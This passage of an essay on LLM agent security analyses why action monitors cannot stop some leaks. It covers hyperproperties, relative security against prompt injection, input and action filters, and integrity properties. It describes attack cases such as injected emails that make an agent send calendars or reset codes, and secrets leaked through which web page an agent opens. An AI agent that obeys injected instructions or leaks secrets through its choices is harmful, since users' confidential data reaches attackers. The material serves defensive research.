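"Answer every customer" is not a safety property, because an agent that hasn't answered yet may still do so. "Answer every customer within an hour" is a safety property, but the monitor can't enforce it, because it can block the agent's actions but can't keep time from passing. Basin, Jugé and colleagues later formalized this distinction in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor that can add actions as well as block them can enforce some further rules, for instance by sending a standard reply before the hour is up.

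A rule also has to cover every way of doing what it forbids. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden. For an agent with a shell, a rule against sending email would have to cover every program and script that can send it.

### Two permitted runs that reveal a secret

Suppose a manager asks an agent to read next year's confidential pay budget and find official guidance for a staff meeting. A public website has one page on redundancies and another on pay rises, and the monitor allows both. The website's operator knows which company the agent works for and can see which page it opens. Three agents might handle the request like this:

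| Agent | If the budget falls | If the budget rises | Does the operator learn about the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opens the redundancy page | Opens the redundancy page | No |
| B | Opens the pay-rise page | Opens the pay-rise page | No |
| C | Opens the redundancy page | Opens the pay-rise page | Yes |

Agent C is the most useful and the only one that leaks. But when the budget falls, C does exactly what A does, and when it rises, C does exactly what B does. A monitor that allows every run of A and B therefore has to allow every run of C. Write *T* for the set of runs an agent can produce and *P* for the set of runs a rule permits. The agent obeys the rule if *T* ⊆ *P*. If A and B both obey it, then

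*T*(C) ⊆ *T*(A) ∪ *T*(B) ⊆ *P*

so C obeys it too. No rule about single runs can accept A and B and reject C.

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call a rule that depends on the whole set of runs a hyperproperty. Formally, it is a collection **H** of permitted sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if *T* ∈ **H**. A secrecy rule could then include *T*(A) and *T*(B) but not *T*(C). Noninterference and all the other information-flow policies they examined are hyperproperties. So is a requirement unrelated to secrecy, that a service's average response time across all runs be below one second, which also can't be checked from one run.

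Blocking more actions never breaks a safety property, but it can break secrecy. Suppose agent D opens one of the two pages at random, whatever the budget, so the operator learns nothing about the budget. If a monitor blocks any page that doesn't fit the budget, D opens the redundancy page only when the budget falls, and the operator learns as much as from C. A check for relevance to the task could undo the protection that decoy pages provide in the same way.

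Other software can compare runs. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys formal languages for rules about multiple runs and algorithms for checking them, including monitoring. But the manager's agent reads only one real budget, so the software would have to run copies of the agent many times on invented budgets. A proof about the program, like the one Garby and colleagues gave for LLMbda, covers all possible runs.

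### The price of a stricter rule

A monitor can still protect the budget by enforcing a safety property that is stricter than necessary, such as "no web requests after reading the budget". The monitor would stop the agent at the same point whether the budget rises or falls, so the operator would learn nothing. It would also stop A and B, which leak nothing, and the manager would get no guidance. Schneider points out that any stricter rule would work in principle, including one that forbids every action.

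How much this rule limits the agent depends on what the agent can do before it reads the secret. Here, it could fetch both pages first and choose between them after reading the budget. That takes one extra request, but it wouldn't work if the budget determined which of thousands of pages the agent needed. In Costa and colleagues' tests, a similar rule for trust more than halved the number of banking tasks that an ordinary agent completed.

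A limit on the number of requests is also a safety property, and the log₂ *N* bound caps how much any agent can reveal within it. Such a limit protects long secrets better than short ones, since a single choice between two pages is enough to reveal whether the budget is rising or falling.

All these rules cover only the channels their writers thought of. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it can't pass information to anyone except its caller. He distinguished three kinds of channel: stored data that another program can read, legitimate outputs such as a bill for the service, and covert channels such as the load the program puts on the computer. An agent's equivalents are its saved notes, the emails a user asks for, and which pages it opens. Complete isolation would close these channels, but few useful programs can work that way. The alternative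 is to find every channel and block it, and Lampson doubted there was a rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

### Measuring only what an injection adds

Strict secrecy would also forbid disclosures that users want. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an assistant that answers meeting requests using the user's calendar. Its replies violate noninterference because they reveal information from the calendar. A policy could permit this disclosure, but someone would have to write one for each task.

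Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted content. An agent leaks the difference between two secrets, *s*₁ and *s*₂, if the attacker can send the same text in both cases and observe different results. The agent is relatively secure if

every pair (*s*₁, *s*₂) that the agent leaks is also a pair that the reference agent leaks.

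If the assistant obeys an email that orders it to send the calendar, it is still relatively secure, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar with a genuine meeting request. It is no longer relatively secure if it also sends a password reset code, because no email would make the reference agent send one.

Dongol applied this definition to 25 small models of agents, with proofs checked by the Isabelle/HOL software. Ten were secure against at least the attacks considered and nine leaked. For the other six, the result depended on conditions such as whether the attacker can see refusals. Several of the models resemble defences from earlier cases:

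| What the monitor does | What an attacker can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraws web access when the agent reads an untrusted email | The injected web request fails | Secure |
| Allows one message per run, with the planned reply sent after the email is read | Use up the allowance with a message containing a secret | Leaks |
| Lets the user approve the next message, whatever it contains | Use the approval for a different message | Leaks |
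| Lets the user approve the exact message | Learn from its timing whether it matches private data | Secure unless the attacker sees timing |
| Checks labels on data but not on branches | Make the agent send 1 or 0 depending on private notes | Leaks |
| Allows only one web address | Make the agent request it only if a secret is 0 | Secure against two attacks, but not this one |

The 1-or-0 leak passes every label check because both numbers are public. Dongol modelled CaMeL's normal mode. CaMeL's strict mode labels branches and is designed to stop this leak, but Dongol leaves it to future work.

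The main theorem is that every plan is relatively secure if, when the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. It assumes that each injected instruction causes a single call, that the monitor's refusals are invisible, that the attacker can't see timing, and that secrets and refusals don't affect when the model obeys injected instructions. The monitor's rule is a safety property, so it can be enforced exactly, but an agent that has to answer an email after reading it would lose the tool it needs. Relative security doesn't count that loss, because the reference agent loses the tool too.

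The definition also doesn't limit how much an attacker learns. Suppose the reference agent answers one guess about a four-digit code with yes or no, and an injection makes the real agent send the whole code. The real agent still counts as relatively secure, because the attacker could have told any two codes apart by guessing one of them. Dongol gives a stricter definition that this agent fails.

Relative security would also accept agent C if its plan included the choice between the two pages, because the reference agent would make the same choice. Dongol treats the plan's own disclosures separately. Any proven limit on what the reference agent reveals also applies to every relatively secure agent. SNOOP is outside this framework because it attacks agents that choose each action as they go and have no fixed plan to compare them with.

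### What the model sees and what it may execute

If the model never reads the pay budget, its choice of page can't reveal it. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, therefore treat access to data and permission to act as separate controls. Write *x* for the items in retrieved data and *a* for the actions the model proposes. The policy has one filter for each, *G* and *P*:

data the model may see = *Gx*

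actions the software must refuse = (*I* − *P*)*a*

where *I* keeps every item, so *I* − *P* keeps only what *P* would remove. A warning in the prompt that some text is untrusted does neither job, because the model still receives the text and can still act on it.

Alpay and Alpay tested several defences on two small models, Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B. In one set of tasks, the retrieved data included another customer's record with a secret marker. In another, a tool result told the model to use a forbidden tool. Each figure comes from eight tasks run on both models:

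| Defence | Revealed the other customer's secret | Proposed the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Marks untrusted text as data | 9 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Hides other customers' secrets | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Removes forbidden tools from tool results | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Combined defence | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Each filter stopped only the problem it was designed for. With so few cases, a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%, and the test counted only exact copies of the marker, so it would have missed a paraphrased secret. The tool defence worked by deleting the forbidden tool's name from the text the model read. Alpay and Alpay didn't test a check on actions before they run, so their results support filtering the model's input but provide little evidence about filter *P* as a monitor.

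If the budget were hidden, the agent could not choose the right page for the manager's request. It would be better for the agent to return both pages and let the manager choose.

### Four properties for the whole run

Qu and colleagues start from what the user wants the agent to do. They compare an agent to a compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions and is correct if those instructions do what the program specifies. An agent similarly translates a request into actions. For the result to match the user's intent, they require four properties:

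| Property | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action follows from an instruction by an authenticated user | An email gets the agent to forward all the user's files |
| Data flow integrity | Sensitive data in a tool call's arguments goes only to authorised destinations | A bug report contains passwords |
| Judgment integrity | Irrelevant text doesn't change the agent's decisions | Self-praise in a paper improves its review |
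| Tool integrity | A tool does only what it declares | An image generator secretly copies a login key |

Instruction integrity allows a user to delegate authority, for example by asking the agent to follow a recipe. Tool integrity matters most for agents such as OpenClaw, whose users install skills written by strangers. Qu and colleagues cite an audit that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 skills.

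They argue that the four properties are jointly sufficient because an agent can do only three things at any step: reason about data, construct an action or execute one. Judgment integrity protects the reasoning. When the agent constructs an action, instruction integrity prevents it from choosing the wrong tool, and data flow integrity keeps the wrong data out of the arguments. Tool integrity protects execution. An attacker can corrupt the run only by corrupting one of these steps, so the four properties together should prevent any such attack.

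Qu and colleagues then assessed eleven defences by examining their designs. "Full" means the defence provably enforces the property, and "partial" means it has a relevant mechanism that an attacker might bypass. PromptArmor and PIA-Detection look for injected instructions in text. The last five systems protect OpenClaw.

| Defence | Instruction | Data flow | Judgment | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
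| PromptArmor, PIA-Detection | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| Task Shield, DRIFT | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| Progent | Partial | Only what its policies specify | None | None |
| CaMeL | Full | Full | None | None |
| NemoClaw | None | None | None | Partial |
| SafeClaw-R | Partial | None | None | Partial |
| IronClaw, SeClaw, Adversa AI's SecureClaw | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

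Adversa AI's SecureClaw is a plugin for OpenClaw, not the system by Ma and Schmid. None of the eleven fully covers all four properties, and none fully covers judgment or tool integrity.

If a full rating requires a proof, CaMeL's two full ratings are too generous. Dongol describes CaMeL's security as argued from its design rather than proved, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in its labels. Lowering the two ratings wouldn't change the overall finding, because CaMeL also lacks the other two properties.

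### Testing the four properties on an honest choice

Agent C satisfies all four properties and still reveals the budget. The manager asked for guidance, so instruction integrity holds. The agent picked the page that fits the budget, and no irrelevant text influenced the decision, so judgment integrity holds. The browser opened the page it was told to open. Data flow integrity, as Qu and colleagues define it, concerns sensitive data in a tool call's arguments. The only argument here is a public web address, so this property holds too, even though the agent's choice of address reveals the budget.

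SNOOP exploits the same gap. Qu and colleagues' argument covers every step an attacker could corrupt, but SNOOP's attacker only has to offer useful references and watch which ones the agent opens. Even if the four properties ensure that the agent does what the user asked, they may not prevent outsiders from learning something by watching it.

Data flow integrity could be extended to treat an address as carrying secret data if a secret influenced the agent's decision to choose it. This would cover agent C and SNOOP, but it would also forbid almost all research on a confidential question, since the question influences which pages are useful to open. The agent could then open only pages it would have opened without knowing the question, or fetch many pages without regard to the question, as SOR does.

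The four properties cover some other leaks through choices. In ZombieAgent, the agent followed instructions in an email to open addresses, which violates instruction integrity. In Dongol's 1-or-0 example, the attacker distorts the answer that selects the branch, which violates judgment integrity. An attacker who can benefit from a correct decision doesn't need to distort the answer, so judgment integrity doesn't rule out that attack.

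### Reducing the risk without a complete guarantee

A practical reply is that an agent can be safe enough without a complete guarantee, which few security measures offer. Qu and colleagues call their four properties an ideal and don't expect current systems to meet them fully. Fine-grained rules stop most wrong payments, information-flow tracking stops most copying of secrets, and a person can confirm the few remaining actions.

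Alpay and Alpay give a formula for how such layers combine. Let *q* be the chance that forbidden data or a forbidden instruction reaches the model, *p* the chance that the model then proposes a violation, *δ* the chance that it proposes one anyway when nothing gets through, and *r* the chance that the final check misses a proposed violation. The probability that a violation is carried out is at most

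*r* × (*qp* + (1 − *q*)*δ*)

Suppose *q* is 10%, *p* is 50%, *δ* is 1% and *r* is 5%. The model proposes a violation in 5.9% of runs, but only about 0.3% of runs end in one, which is a large improvement even though none of the layers is perfect.

In a residual attack, however, the harmful action complies with the rules, so the final check permits it. For those attacks *r* is 100%, and the risk in this example goes back up to 5.9%. A finer rule helps if it can distinguish the harmful action from legitimate ones, as when NOMOS required a known payee. It doesn't help with agent C, which takes only actions that are harmless on their own.

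Confirmation has a similar weakness. A manager asked to let the agent open the redundancy page sees a sensible request from one run and will probably approve it. To notice the leak, the manager would have to think about which page the agent would have opened if the budget had been different, and who can see which page it opens.

The practical reply is still right for many agents. If an agent buys office supplies, a spending limit caps the loss, and few people would mind if a shop learned which paper the company prefers. The reply is much weaker when a single bit of information is valuable, such as whether a company plans redundancies or whether a patient is researching a particular disease. Keeping the secret from the model, or having the agent fetch the same pages whatever the secret is, then helps the user more than another check on each action.
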